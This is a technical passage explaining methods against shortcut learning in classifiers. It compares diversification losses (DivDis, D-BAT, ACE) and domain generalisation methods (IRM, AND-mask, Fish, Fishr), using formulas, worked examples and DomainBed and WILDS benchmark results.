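Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the classifiers. The most efficient is to request labels for the inputs on which the classifiers' outputs differ most. They used 16 such labels in most experiments, and found that one was enough on MNIST-CIFAR, whose images combine a digit with a vehicle. Labelling a random sample also works but is less efficient. If the shortcut and the intended feature disagree on a tenth of the inputs, about nine in ten random labels will go to inputs on which the two classifiers give the same answer. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each classifier uses, if they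 know which region should matter.

The success of the first stage depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut and the intended feature indicate different labels. The mix rate is 0 if the new photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, 1 if they show only cows on sand and camels on grass, and 0.5 if each animal is equally likely to appear on either background. Developers rarely know the mix rate, because measuring it requires knowing both features. Three methods for making models disagree rely on different assumptions about it.

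### Three losses

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head $f_i$ acts as a separate classifier, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between the predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ of two heads on the unlabelled inputs. It is zero when the predictions are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third term stops a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled inputs the same label. It pulls the share of each predicted label towards an expected share $p(y)$, usually that label's share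 in the training data.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximal disagreement because two heads can disagree on every example while using the same feature, if one reverses the other's answers.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, nevertheless chose maximal disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, first trains an ordinary model $h_1$. It then trains a separate model $h_2$ to minimise

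$$\mathcal{L}(h_2) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to label 0 for the unlabelled input $x$, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance of getting two different labels when drawing one from each model. If both models are 99% confident, an input on which they agree adds 3.92 to the average and an input on which they disagree adds only 0.02. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after the other because training them together was unstable. It could also lose the simplest solution, which may turn out to be the right one.

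The D-BAT paper proves that its method works in a small case with two binary features, colour and shape. Both always equal the label in training, and the first model uses only colour. A second model that minimises the D-BAT loss then uses only shape. The proof assumes that the unlabelled inputs all have colour-shape combinations missing from the training data (a mix rate of 1).

ACE, which Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, introduced, asks for disagreement on only some of the inputs. The developer sets a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. With two heads and $N$ unlabelled inputs, the method takes the $k = N\bar r/2$ inputs that are most likely to get a 0 from the first head and a 1 from the second, and the $k$ inputs most likely to get the opposite pair. It then treats those predictions as if they were correct labels:

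$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}}\big[-\log p_1(0) - \log p_2(1)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1(1) - \log p_2(0)\big]$$

The method selects the two sets, $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$, again for every batch. Random initial weights make the heads differ slightly at the start of training, and the loss enlarges these differences. The method raises the bound gradually from zero to $\bar r$ so that early mistakes count for less. Inputs outside the two sets add nothing to this loss, so the heads can agree on them.

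### Why the ideal mix rates differ

Suppose one model has learned the intended feature and the other the shortcut, and each is 99% confident in every prediction. This is the pair of models that the developer wants. If the two labels are equally common for both features, the formulas above give this pair the following disagreement losses:

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
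|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The columns have different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. When the DivDis or D-BAT loss is high, training moves away from the wanted pair even after reaching it.

The DivDis loss is zero at a mix rate of 0.5, where the shortcut carries no information about the intended feature. At a mix rate of 1, the two models always give opposite answers, so each prediction determines the other and the mutual information is large. The D-BAT loss falls steadily as the mix rate rises, because every input on which the models agree adds to it, even when both are right. ACE works equally well for the wanted pair of models at any mix rate at or above its bound. Below the bound, too few inputs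 separate the two features, so ACE pushes the models apart on inputs where they should agree.

Daniels and colleagues prove a general version for two models. They call a loss proper if no pair of models can get a lower loss than the wanted pair. Under complete correlation, D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1, and ACE only if its bound for each direction of disagreement is no higher than the true rate. For DivDis, if the two features are positive for shares $a$ and $b$ of the unlabelled inputs, the required mix rate is

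$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

The required rate is 0.5 whenever either feature is positive for half of the inputs. If each feature is positive for only 10% of inputs, the required rate is 0.18. Positives would be similarly rare for monitors that detect rare kinds of harm, so a balanced mix of agreeing and disagreeing inputs would not suit them.

Training with a proper loss can still fail to find the wanted pair. For example, the ordinary training loss, with no disagreement term, is proper because the wanted pair fits every training label, but two copies of the shortcut model also fit every label.

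### A classifier that rotates away from the answer

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of the mix rate with a two-dimensional example. The inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The intended rule labels a point 1 if it lies in the right half, and the shortcut rule labels it 1 if it lies in the bottom half. The training points all come from the top left and bottom right quarters, where the two rules agree.

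Every classifier in the example is a straight line through the centre. The first has learned the shortcut, so its line is horizontal. Rotating this line anticlockwise by up to 90° moves it through the top right and bottom left quarters, which contain no training points, so every line in this range fits all the labels. The intended rule is the vertical line, at 90°.

Suppose first that all the unlabelled points lie in the top right and bottom left quarters, which is a mix rate of 1. D-BAT trains the second classifier to disagree with the first on all of them. Only the vertical line does that and fits the labels, so D-BAT finds the intended rule. Independence requires the two classifiers to disagree on half of the points. The diagonal line does this, but it follows neither rule.

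Now let a share $m$ of the unlabelled points lie in those two quarters, with the rest in the quarters that the training data cover. A classifier that fits the labels can disagree with the first one only within the share $m$. To disagree on half of all the points, it has to do so on a fraction $1/(2m)$ of the points in that share. For mix rates from 0.5 to 1, this fixes the angle of the line:

$$\theta = 90^\circ - \arctan\left(2 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

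D-BAT behaves differently because it penalises agreement in the training quarters as well. If the classifiers always output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, a single agreement makes its loss infinite. The only way to avoid this is to reverse the shortcut rule everywhere, at an angle of 180°, even though this gets every training label wrong. The accuracies below are for test points spread evenly over the square:

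| Mix rate | Angle with independence | Accuracy | Angle with maximal disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 75% | 90° | 100% |
| 0.75 | 56° | 83% | 180° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 100% | 180° | 50% |

The labelled data and the intended rule are the same in every row. When Benoit and colleagues trained real linear classifiers, whose probabilities are less extreme, D-BAT's line turned gradually from 90° towards 180° as the mix rate fell, instead of jumping. Small neural networks showed the same pattern. The calculation applies to a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after the other. The original version, which trains them together, also found the intended rule at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed it at 1.

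This example explains an argument between the inventors of the two methods. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information the wrong measure because, on a task like this one, it ranks the diagonal above the correct vertical line. But they tested it only on unlabelled points from the two missing quarters, where their own method, D-BAT, works best. With points from all four quarters, their objection would apply to D-BAT instead.

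### Results with planted shortcuts

When the unlabelled data suit the method, the gains can be large. Lee and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, in which the background matches the bird in every training image. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. All the methods had two models or heads:

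| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 33.4% |
| Random ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Using labels to choose between the random ensemble's two models made almost no difference, because neither model had learned to use the bird. The comparison puts the gradient-alignment penalty at a disadvantage, since Teney and colleagues used it with far more than two models and without any unlabelled images. DivDis with 4 labels from the new conditions also did better than two methods that retrain a model on 128 such labels.

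On MNIST-CIFAR, where the vehicle is the intended feature, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy. Ordinary training, group DRO and a method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples did no better than guessing. Group DRO and the reweighting method need training examples where the shortcut fails, and this training set has none.

Pagliardini and colleagues got similar results on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training and 73.3% with D-BAT. On images that combine a digit with a coat or a dress, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 94.8%. They used labelled validation images in which the digit was random to choose the better of the two models, so these figures also depend on some labels from the new conditions.

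They then replaced the unlabelled images with ones that contained neither of the two classes. For MNIST-CIFAR, this meant digits next to frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 pictures, but no cars or trucks. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% on MNIST-CIFAR and from 94.8% to 89.0% on the clothing images.

The drop probably happens because unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. The second model could use the digit for images with vehicles and reverse that rule for images with animals. It would then fit every label and disagree with the first model on every animal image, without learning to tell cars from trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when recognising the new inputs is easier than learning another feature. Larger networks can recognise them more easily, so they needed a weaker penalty. The best penalty weight $\alpha$ ranged from 1 on some datasets to one millionth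 on others.

Benoit and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST-CIFAR with oracle selection, changing only the mix rate of the unlabelled images. As in the two-dimensional example, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Near a mix rate of 0, both methods dropped to chance accuracy because the unlabelled images looked just like the training images. Changing the strength of the disagreement loss or the number of models did not make up for an unsuitable mix rate.

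The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities. Here the task was to recognise hair colour, and every training image showed either a blond woman or a dark-haired man:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained one model at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its own ideal rate, but using the other method's ideal rate lowered accuracy by less than two points. Having some unlabelled images that broke the shortcut mattered far more than having exactly the right share. These accuracies are averages, though, so a large loss in a small group could be hard to see.

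### Pretraining and architecture

The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods on the completely correlated Waterbirds images with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of them. ViT is a transformer for images and ResNet-50 is an older type of image network:

| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
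|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT, pretrained to fill in hidden patches | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained by comparing images (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

D-BAT scored 10 points lower with the second-best network than with the best, and DivDis scored 21 points lower. Without pretraining, neither method scored above 25%. DivDis scored lower here than in Lee and colleagues' own test, perhaps partly because Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the images and switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies in training.

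No network was best on every dataset. The label-pretrained ViT had failed on the birds with DivDis, but it was the best choice for both methods on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles. DivDis still lowered its accuracy on Office-Home from 75.9% with ordinary training to 70.7%, while D-BAT raised it to 79.2%. A network's accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict how well it would work with either method.

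Benoit and colleagues then built a case in which the better architecture depends on the unlabelled data. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, which gave the intended labels. They also took two other labellings of the same images, one especially easy for a plain multilayer network to learn and one especially easy for a ResNet-18. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agree. With ordinary training, each network should then learn the labelling that is easiest for it, and the trained network becomes D-BAT's first model.

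They prepared two sets of unlabelled images. In one, the plain network's favoured labelling was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In the other, these roles were reversed:

| Unlabelled images | Plain network with D-BAT | ResNet-18 with D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network's favoured labelling always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's favoured labelling always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

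D-BAT succeeds when disagreeing with the first model on every unlabelled image gives the right answer, which requires the first model's shortcut to fail on all of them. Which shortcut the first model learns depends on its architecture, so the same images have a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other. Repeating the experiment with a ViT and a ResNet-18 gave a similar but weaker reversal (76.4% against 58.1%, then 68.1% against 79.0%).

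The researchers designed the data to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. It does show that each shortcut has its own mix rate in the unlabelled data. A developer who has estimated the rate for answer length would have to estimate it separately for confident tone.

### Why more models didn't help

Training more models does not always help when two are not enough. Benoit and colleagues tested whether using up to five models would let the second-best networks catch up with the best. On the Waterbirds images, the best D-BAT model stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth models all scored about 45%. The best DivDis head scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. With up to 64 heads, DivDis got worse, apparently because averaging the loss over so many pairs made it hard to optimise. With Teney and colleagues' gradient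 penalty, however, 32 models did better than 8 on the collages.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect much from training more models. Benoit and colleagues proved that a very large set of models can disagree as much as required while none does better than chance. For $N$ new inputs with two possible labels, there can be $2N - 1$ models such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is right on more than half.

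The case of four inputs shows how this works. Write R where a model is right and W where it is wrong. With only two labels, two models agree on an input exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Consider these eight patterns:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRR | RRWW | RWRW | RWWR |
| WWWW | WWRR | WRWR | WRRW |

Any two patterns match in at most two of the four places. RRRR is the perfect model, so each of the other seven models is right at most half the time. Removing the perfect model leaves seven models that are as diverse as the method requires and no better than guessing.

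Longer patterns are built the same way. Each pattern produces two new ones, one by appending a copy of itself and the other by appending its exact opposite. This doubles both the length and the number of patterns, and any two still match in at most half of their places. The result is a Hadamard code, which engineers use to correct errors in transmitted messages. For 1,024 inputs, it gives 2,047 diverse models that all fail. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for more than two labels when the number of labels is prime.

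All these models can fit the training data, because a flexible enough network can learn the correct training labels while assigning any labels to the new inputs. The theorem shows that such sets of models exist, but not that training will find them. If diversification works with two models, as it did in several experiments, the disagreement loss can't be the whole explanation. Something else must steer training towards useful features, and the differences between pretrained networks suggest what it is.

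That influence doesn't always lead the model to the intended feature. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a planted shortcut, Benoit and colleagues trained two fresh networks on new images labelled by D-BAT's model. The two networks agreed on 82% of further images, compared with 63% when the labels were random. The D-BAT model had therefore learned a pattern that other networks could also learn, but its accuracy was only 60.1%, not far above guessing.

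### How well ACE works

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with complete correlation, including MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds, celebrity photographs and sentence pairs. They tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and measured how well the two heads together recovered the intended feature and the shortcut. They used the test labels to match each head to a feature.

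ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected from the proofs. D-BAT's typical accuracy was low at every mix rate, probably because some of the datasets had no feature that was clearly easier to learn. D-BAT needs its first model to learn one feature cleanly, because the second model gets no clear training signal from disagreeing with a model that mixes both.

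Although a low bound is safe according to the proof, the accuracy of ACE with a bound of 0.1 fell as the mix rate rose. The loss remained proper, but when the bound is far below the true rate, the method requires disagreement on only a small part of the inputs that could separate the features.

The researchers also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where some training images contradict the background:

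| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 8.1 points for DivDis). Its advantage is clearer in the last column. One of ACE's heads learned to recognise the background well, while the corresponding DivDis head still mixed background and bird, so a person inspecting the heads would find ACE's easier to tell apart.

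D-BAT's 33.1% varied even more, with a standard deviation of 23.4 points, and may reflect the settings more than the method. Daniels and colleagues gave the disagreement loss a weight of 0.15, carried over from their experiments with complete correlation. Pagliardini and colleagues had used labelled validation images to choose the weight for ordinary Waterbirds. They found 0.0001 best, and with it D-BAT raised average accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%. When Daniels and colleagues trained the first model on background labels to give it a clean feature, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3%.

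### Tuning without labels

The weight of the disagreement loss is hard to set if the developer has no labels from the new conditions. Lee and colleagues argue that accuracy on held-out training data works well enough for choosing it in DivDis, because on Waterbirds that accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy. Daniels and colleagues object that this can't work under complete correlation, where a model that uses only the shortcut gets a perfect score. In their experiments, the loss on held-out training data was unrelated to how well DivDis did on test data.

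For ACE, they instead add the disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled inputs to the ordinary validation loss. This total predicted test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but less consistently for DivDis and D-BAT. Their losses can be high for good models when the mix rate is wrong, as the calculation for the wanted pair shows.

The same total can help choose ACE's lower bound. In theory, it stays about the same as the bound rises, then jumps once the bound passes the true mix rate, because there are then too few inputs on which the heads can disagree. A developer can therefore train with a range of bounds and pick the highest one before the jump, though this takes many training runs. The jump was easy to see on artificial images and less clear on birds and faces. Daniels and colleagues call their cut-off for the jump ad hoc because they chose it knowing the true mix rates and test results.

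They name this sensitivity to the bound as one of two basic limits of ACE. The other is that heads can fit the training labels and still satisfy the loss by disagreeing over unrelated features. If a third feature, such as image brightness, also varies in the unlabelled data, a head can use it to decide when to disagree, even if the bound is set correctly. They also tried ACE on detecting tampered measurements.

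### Disagreement without a separate set of inputs

For a large and varied dataset, it may be unclear what unlabelled inputs would break its shortcuts. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore do without them. Their method applies the D-BAT loss to the training examples themselves, mainly to the hard ones. If $c_n$ is the ensemble's classification loss on example $n$ and $\bar c$ is the average in the current batch, the disagreement loss on that example gets the weight

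$$\alpha_n = \frac{c_n}{\bar c^{\,2}}$$

An example with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2 and a weight of 4 when it has fallen to 0.5. The pressure to disagree therefore grows as the models learn. It starts low because a high loss early in training may only mean that the models haven't learned much yet. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained transformer.

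Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles on the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs and averaged the models' outputs. They tested them on ordinary photographs, on ImageNet-A (photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong), on ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) and on heavily corrupted images. DivDis and D-BAT used ImageNet-R as their unlabelled data:

| Ensemble of five models | Ordinary | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Corrupted |
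|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ensemble | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| DivDis | 85.1% | 36.3% | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| D-BAT | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% | 40.3% |
| Disagreement on hard training examples | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 40.7% |

DivDis and D-BAT did worse than a random ensemble on ImageNet-R, although both were trained using unlabelled images from it. Training models to disagree on hard training examples helped on all three shifted sets. An ensemble of 50 models trained this way reached 50.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 83.6%, about two points below a random ensemble of the same size.

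The gain came from averaging, not from finding one especially good model. The best of the five models, chosen using the test labels, scored 38.3% on ImageNet-A and 45.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 37.9% and 44.9% for the best member of the random ensemble. In the planted-shortcut experiments, DivDis and D-BAT were instead meant to produce one model that learned the intended feature, so that the developer could discard the others.

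More disagreement isn't always useful, either. In the ensemble that best detected corrupted images, the five models gave five different answers even to ordinary photographs, so at most one of them could be right.

ImageNet has no single planted shortcut, and its hard examples probably include many that contradict the easier cues. When the features are completely correlated, no such examples exist. In the $(3y, y)$ data, every input is equally easy and the two features always agree, so two models can disagree on that data only if one gets a training label wrong.

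## Benchmarks with real domain shifts

Training data from several known sources can sometimes show whether a feature is reliable elsewhere, which a single pool of data can't. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this by adding a second puzzle book to the example of the chess book with red arrows. The solutions in the second book are handwritten, so looking for arrows or handwriting helps with only one of the books, while learning chess helps with both.

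Researchers call such sources environments or domains. Domain generalisation is the study of how to train on several domains and do well on an unseen one. It has benchmarks made of real photographs and text.

### Four ways to compare environments

Suppose each answer is either good ($y = 1$) or bad ($y = -1$), and a model has two input features, quality and length, that are also $1$ or $-1$. Quality matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Length matches it 90% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second. Given the label, the two features are independent. The model's score is $f = w_q q + w_\ell \ell$, and its loss $R_e$ in environment $e$ is half the mean squared difference between $f$ and $y$.

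Ordinary training pools the environments. Length then matches the label 80% of the time, so it gets the larger weight, and the model follows length whenever the features disagree. A model that uses only quality does slightly worse in training but much better if length becomes misleading:

| | Ordinary model | Quality-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on quality and length | (0.35, 0.49) | (0.5, 0) |
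| Accuracy in training | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy if length matches the label 10% of the time | 10% | 75% |
| Derivative of the loss as the score is scaled up, by environment | −0.064, 0.064 | 0, 0 |
| Cosine between the environments' gradients | −1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error, by environment | 0.36, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the fourth row. It checks whether multiplying the score by a constant would lower the loss in any environment. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a practical version that minimises

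$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The ordinary model's predictions are too cautious in the first environment, where length is very reliable, and too confident in the second. No single change of scale can fix both. For these data, only the quality-only model and the weights $(0, 0)$ make the derivative zero in both environments. The $(0, 0)$ model predicts nothing and has a higher loss, so the best solution under a very strong penalty is to use quality alone.

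Parascandolo and colleagues' method, the AND-mask, changes the updates instead of the loss. With $d$ environments, it applies the average gradient to weight $\theta_j$ only if

$$\Big| \sum_e \operatorname{sign}\big(\partial R_e / \partial \theta_j\big) \Big| \ge \tau d$$

and otherwise leaves that weight alone. The threshold $\tau$ sets how much agreement is necessary. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, both weights in the example grow at first, because both features help in both environments. Once the weight on length reaches about 0.35, a further increase would help in the first environment and hurt in the second, so the mask freezes it. The weight on quality continues to about 0.36. Quality now narrowly outweighs length, which is enough for 75% accuracy everywhere, but the model still relies on both almost equally.

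The mask is stricter when there are more environments, because gradients with random signs would agree half the time across two environments but only 0.2% of the time across ten. Parascandolo and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the intended feature was a complicated spiral pattern and each environment had its own simple shortcut. It was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy, ahead of dropout, weight decay and IRM. When they treated each CIFAR-10 photograph as its own environment, the mask stopped a network from memorising random labels but still let it learn from the real ones. However, a high threshold can create what *SAND-mask* (2021) calls "dead zones", where the mask blocks so many updates that training can get stuck.

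Fish, from Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, rewards a model when the environments' gradients point the same way. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the loss in environment $i$ with respect to the weights, and there are $S$ environments, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} - \gamma\, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

Minimising this directly is slow, so Fish uses an approximation. It copies the model, trains the copy for one step on each environment in turn, then moves the original model's weights part of the way towards the copy's.

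At the ordinary solution in the example, the two gradients are exact opposites because they have to cancel. At the quality-only solution, they point in the same direction, towards using length, because that would lower the loss in both environments. The reward therefore has to outweigh the reduction in loss from using length.

Fishr looks at individual examples. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute the gradient for every example, take the variance $\mathbf{v}_e$ of these gradients in each environment, and penalise differences from the average variance $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$:

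$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e} \|\mathbf{v}_e - \bar{\mathbf{v}}\|^2$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. A shortcut that works better in one environment leaves smaller errors there, and smaller errors produce smaller gradients. If the example's model also had a constant term, the variance of that term's gradient would be the mean squared error in the table's last row. It differs between environments for the ordinary model and is equal for the quality-only model.

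### Agreement between environments, disagreement between models

These methods reward alignment, while diversity penalties such as the one from Teney and colleagues punish it, because the two approaches compare different things. Fish compares how data from different environments would change the weights of a single model. Agreement is evidence that a feature works in all of those environments. A diversity penalty compares how several models respond to the same input. Agreement there means that the models have probably found the same feature, which leaves fewer alternatives to choose from.

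Diversity penalties don't need environment labels, but the developer later needs other information to choose a model. Alignment methods use environment labels during training, which only helps if the shortcut's reliability varies between environments. Splitting the $(3y, y)$ data into two environments gives both the same gradient, so none of the four methods would change the 9:1 split between the features. A diversity penalty could still produce a model that uses the second feature.

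### Too few environments

The worked example has two environments and one shortcut. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied the case of more shortcuts. In their model, the intended features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the average values of $d_e$ shortcut features vary between environments. They proved that if everything is linear, IRM recovers the intended features when there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, some rule that uses shortcuts satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the intended rule.

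Two shortcuts are enough to see why. Suppose length and confident tone have the same amount of noise, and good answers have these averages, with the signs reversed for bad answers:

| Environment | Length | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The sum of length and confidence predicts the label equally well in the first two environments, so IRM trained on only those two uses it as a reliable feature. The sum is not reliable in the third environment. Text and images probably have many more shortcut dimensions than a developer has environments.

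Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that more environments may not be enough for nonlinear models. They constructed a classifier that uses only the intended features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinary model everywhere else. With 100 shortcut dimensions, it can match the ideal classifier on all but about four training examples in a million, so the IRM penalty is almost the same for both. In an environment far from the training ones, it relies on the shortcuts and does worse than chance if they have reversed. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore shortcuts on inputs outside the range of the training environments, though the proof doesn't show that training would find such a classifier.

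If the training environments cover that range, ordinary training may also work. Shi and colleagues made images of squares and ovals in which each environment had its own pair of colours, one for each shape. With 10 environments, Fish was over 90% accurate on images with randomly assigned colours, while ordinary training was close to chance. With 40 or more environments, ordinary training reached 95%.

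IRM can also fail on simple problems. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found cases close to IRM's original motivating examples where the practical version misses the intended rule and does worse than ordinary training. They also found that IRM is very sensitive to which examples are sampled.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. It contained seven image datasets, including PACS (objects in four visual styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different camera locations) and two sets of altered digits. Each domain served in turn as the unseen test domain.

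They compared ordinary training with eight other methods. Every method got 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty's strength, and they repeated the whole study three times. This took 45,900 trained networks. They then chose among the settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, by accuracy on a training domain left out of training, or by accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. The last is oracle selection, which they included for comparison but don't consider a valid benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the methods:

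| Method | Training-domain examples | Left-out domain | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

CORAL and MMD push the network's internal features towards the same distribution in every domain. None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule. The largest gain was 0.9 points, for MMD when a left-out domain was used for selection, and it came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits.

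Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made ordinary training a stronger baseline by using a larger pretrained network than most earlier work, varying the training images more and tuning carefully. On PACS, ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. They point out that other methods might also improve with the same techniques, so the result doesn't refute the earlier papers.

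On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depends on the selection rule. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this dataset alongside IRM, and it was later used to test spectral decoupling. In their test environment, where colour is usually misleading, IRM raised accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, while a model that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. DomainBed averages accuracy over all three environments, using each in turn as the test domain. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% on this measure and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on training-domain examples instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

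The quality and length example suggests why. The ordinary model, which relies on length, is 80% accurate in the training environments, and the quality-only model is 75% accurate. A developer who selects on training accuracy will therefore pick the ordinary model, even if a penalty has produced the right one.

### Results for Fish and Fishr

Fish averaged 67.1% on DomainBed, almost the same as the 67.0% for ordinary training, when models were selected using examples from the training domains. Shi and colleagues also tested Fish on WILDS, a benchmark built from practical problems such as tumour detection across hospitals. It did better than their own runs of ordinary training on four of six tasks.

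The largest gain was on a collection of online comments, where the lowest accuracy across demographic groups rose from 58.1% to 72.8%. These groups also appear in the training data, so the shift changes the mix of cases but doesn't introduce a new kind of input. Group DRO and simple reweighting, which are designed for such shifts, also did well, reaching 69.1% and 66.2%.

Fish did not help on the two tasks with the most domains. It lowered the score from 25.1 to 22.0 on wildlife photographs from 324 locations and left it at 53.3% on reviews by 7,676 Amazon customers. Shi and colleagues suspect the number of domains is the cause. A developer who treated each rater of a reward model's training data as a separate domain could face the same problem.

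Ramé and colleagues reported larger gains for Fishr, using oracle selection:

| Method | All seven datasets | Without coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| AND-mask | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Fish | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| Fishr | 70.8% | 71.1% |

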